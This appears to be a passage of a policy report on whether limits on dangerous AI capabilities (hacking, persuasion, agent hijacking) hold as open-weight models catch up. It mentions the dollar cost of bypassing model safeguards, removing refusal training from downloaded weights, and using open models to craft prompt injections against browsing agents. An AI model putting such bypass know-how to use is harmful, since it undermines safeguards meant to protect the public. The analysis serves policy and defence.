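It would also help to know what an attack costs the attacker. The research organisation FAR.AI has measured this cost for attempts to trick models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A similar figure for hijacking would let an insurer compare the cost of an attack with what a thief could steal. An agent that costs $50,000 to hijack may be safe enough for someone with $500 in the bank, though not if the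 same attack would also work on thousands of other people's agents.

Data is less useful for pricing the risk of persuasion. Longer experiments with real users could show how far a chatbot moves opinions and how long the effect lasts. They can't establish the monetary cost of a changed vote, so regulators will have to decide how much influence to tolerate without that figure.

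## Do limits hold once others have the same capability?

One developer's limits on a dangerous capability prevent little harm if another developer offers the same capability to anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, can check who uses their models and restrict what those models do, but they can't stop another developer from releasing an open-weight model with the same hacking skills.

Supporters of limits argue that even a delay is useful. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Critics reply that limits hinder honest users immediately, while attackers only have to wait or go elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked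 unverified users at the first prompt on all 50 hacking tasks. An honest researcher who is blocked may turn to an open model, and so may a criminal. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes.

Which side is right depends on how long the limits last and what defenders do in the meantime.

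### How long the lead lasts

In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated a smaller gap in general ability, which averaged four months between January and May.

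In July AISI estimated the gap in hacking at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a closed model nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model four months older. Epoch's later figure is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened.

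Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trailed by the lag Epoch reports, one with similar skills would have been due in October or early November. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen, and open-weight models may take longer to match them.

Another closed model caught up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it did slightly better than Mythos on individual expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. But OpenAI also restricted how much its model would help with hacking. Anthropic's lead of about two weeks over its closest rival matters less to defenders than the lead of about half a year that restricted models had over unrestricted ones.

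The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor private copies or ban their users, and anyone with the parameters can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

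Z.ai showed some restraint in August, when it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare, and once the parameters are released, anyone who downloads them can remove many of the controls.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

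A limit on access can also fail before any rival develops the same capability. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story two days later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic opened an investigation and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond an outside vendor's systems.

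The reports describe no cyberattack, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But the group got in through a supplier even though Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully. A larger programme would have more ways in, because each new partner brings its own staff and contractors. This kind of leak is still less serious than theft of the model itself, because Anthropic can cancel a login but couldn't recall a stolen copy.

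### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing's partners verified 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic verified another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as critical or high severity. These figures don't show how many flaws were repaired. Some partners repaired theirs quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine.

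The fullest public record of repairs covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
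| Flaws repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Its author, Patrick Garrity, compared the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings, which made the project look like "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger also shows fewer fixes than the dashboard, perhaps because Anthropic withholds details of recent findings. But even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

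People are the main bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Defenders' head start is less useful if volunteer maintainers spend it sorting false alarms.

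Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That may mean the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that defenders fixed the important ones in time, or that attackers had easier options.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge the project, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If Mythos was no better, withholding it gained defenders little, because attackers could have found the same flaws with other tools. But AISI's results suggest that Mythos was an advance, at least at carrying out long attacks, which takes more than finding flaws.

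OpenAI has put more emphasis on repairs. In June it said that defenders now had more software flaws to fix than they could handle, and more than 30 open-source projects joined its effort to fix them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that OpenAI's code scanner had checked 30,000 codebases since March and automatically judged over 500,000 findings fixed. That total isn't comparable with Anthropic's 629, because software judged whether the findings were fixed and many of them may be minor.

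*A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that one run of the company's system found 948 flaws in Linux that could give someone with limited access to a computer full control of it. The system wrote a patch for each, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Johnson reports that the owners have patched them all, though in its own summary OpenAI says only that the system generated the patches. Most of these repairs probably came too late to be part of the spring's head start, but sending a patch with each report saves maintainers a lot of work.

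A repair protects people only after they install it. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The repair can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. That wait now protects users less, because a capable model can work out the attack from the patch.

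These delays use up most of the lead. Suppose a model finds a flaw on its first day, the maintainer takes the 90 days that Anthropic's policy has normally allowed, and users take another three months to install the patch. The repair arrives after about six months, just before an open-weight model catches up. A flaw found in the third month would still be unpatched when it does. From January 2027 Anthropic will cut the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. That would bring the total for a serious flaw down to about four months, but only if volunteer maintainers have enough time to meet the deadline.

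The head start therefore helped organisations that could act on it quickly, such as Mozilla, much more than it helped small projects. Developers that ask the public to accept a limit should also pay for the repairs the limit is supposed to allow.

### A small model that learned to persuade

Limits on persuasion gain even less time, because much of the ability has already spread. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale.

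Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Training a finished model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference.

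The most important result for gating is that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, when a second model chose its replies. The researchers trained this second model on data from earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, Llama wrote several possible replies and the second model picked the most promising one.

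A political campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without asking a leading developer for access. It would need data from many conversations with real people, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded party or a foreign government. The chatbot might also be less accurate than a commercial one, because the methods that made models more persuasive in these experiments also tended to make them less accurate. A rule that applies only to the largest models would not cover it.

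Gating could still keep a campaign from using the most persuasive models. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but newer models have beaten champion debaters. A campaign also has to reach voters, and few people will choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a party's chatbot. Social networks and messaging services can limit automated accounts whichever model runs them, so limits may work better there than on the model itself.

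### Why browser users still benefit

A provider's limits on browsing agents still protect its own users even if competitors impose none. For example, an agent without access to its user's email can't leak it. Similarly, a secure backup protects a coding agent's owner whichever model the agent uses.

The spread of capability still matters somewhat, because an attacker can use an open-weight model to write and test prompt injections, much as OpenAI used a language model to attack its own agent. This makes fixed limits on what an agent can do more valuable relative to training it to resist injections.

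### Defences that don't depend on the model

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, society can try to make them less harmful. Rescorla recommends focusing on the downstream effects of misuse. For example, a bank could hold the first payment to a new payee for a day, giving the customer time to notice fraud whether the scammer used Claude, an open-weight model or no AI. Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful. For disinformation, Rescorla suggests better ways to prove where genuine content came from, since software can't reliably detect every fake.

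Open models can strengthen these defences too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

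Papadatos is right about hospitals, which can't switch off their scanners whenever a patch appears. Some medical equipment also runs old software that only the manufacturer can update. Power stations and water companies have similar problems. Rescorla also thinks the situation now favours attackers and may for some time. Defence is therefore weakest in some of the places where an attack would do the most harm. A few extra months could help these places most, if someone pays for the work.

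Defence against persuasion is also slow, because researchers may discover a hidden campaign only after the election. A short warning about persuasive chatbots has worked well in experiments, but voters have to see it before they talk to the chatbot.

### What competition does to each option

Competition affects the ways of living with a hazard differently.

| Option | If a rival developer is less strict | If another country is less strict |
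|---|---|---|
| Accepting the remaining risk | A careful developer may accept more risk to avoid losing customers | A government may lower its standards to help its own companies |
| Capability gating | Users who fail the check can go to the rival | A foreign open-weight model can give everyone the ability |
| Deployment restrictions | Some users switch to an agent that can do more, but those who stay are protected | A country can restrict products sold there, but has little control over downloaded models |
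| Liability and insurance | The same law covers both companies, so the careless one also pays | Victims may struggle to sue a developer abroad |
| Disclosure duties | A company that volunteers bad news may lose business, unless its rivals must disclose too | A government may keep a software flaw secret so that it can spy on others |
| Society's own defences | They work against misuse of either company's model | They work against foreign models too, and a repair to shared software helps every country |

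Competition between developers doesn't always weaken limits. After Anthropic gave vetted defenders early access to powerful models, OpenAI and Google did the same, and a company that sells to banks has a commercial reason to be strict. But a developer that holds back alone risks losing customers without preventing the harm, so rules that apply to all developers matter most for gating access.

Competition between states is harder to manage. In June the United States could bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 because an American company controlled access to it. The government has no such power over a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk don't seem to cover open models so far. That would limit the reviews to models that a developer can still withdraw.
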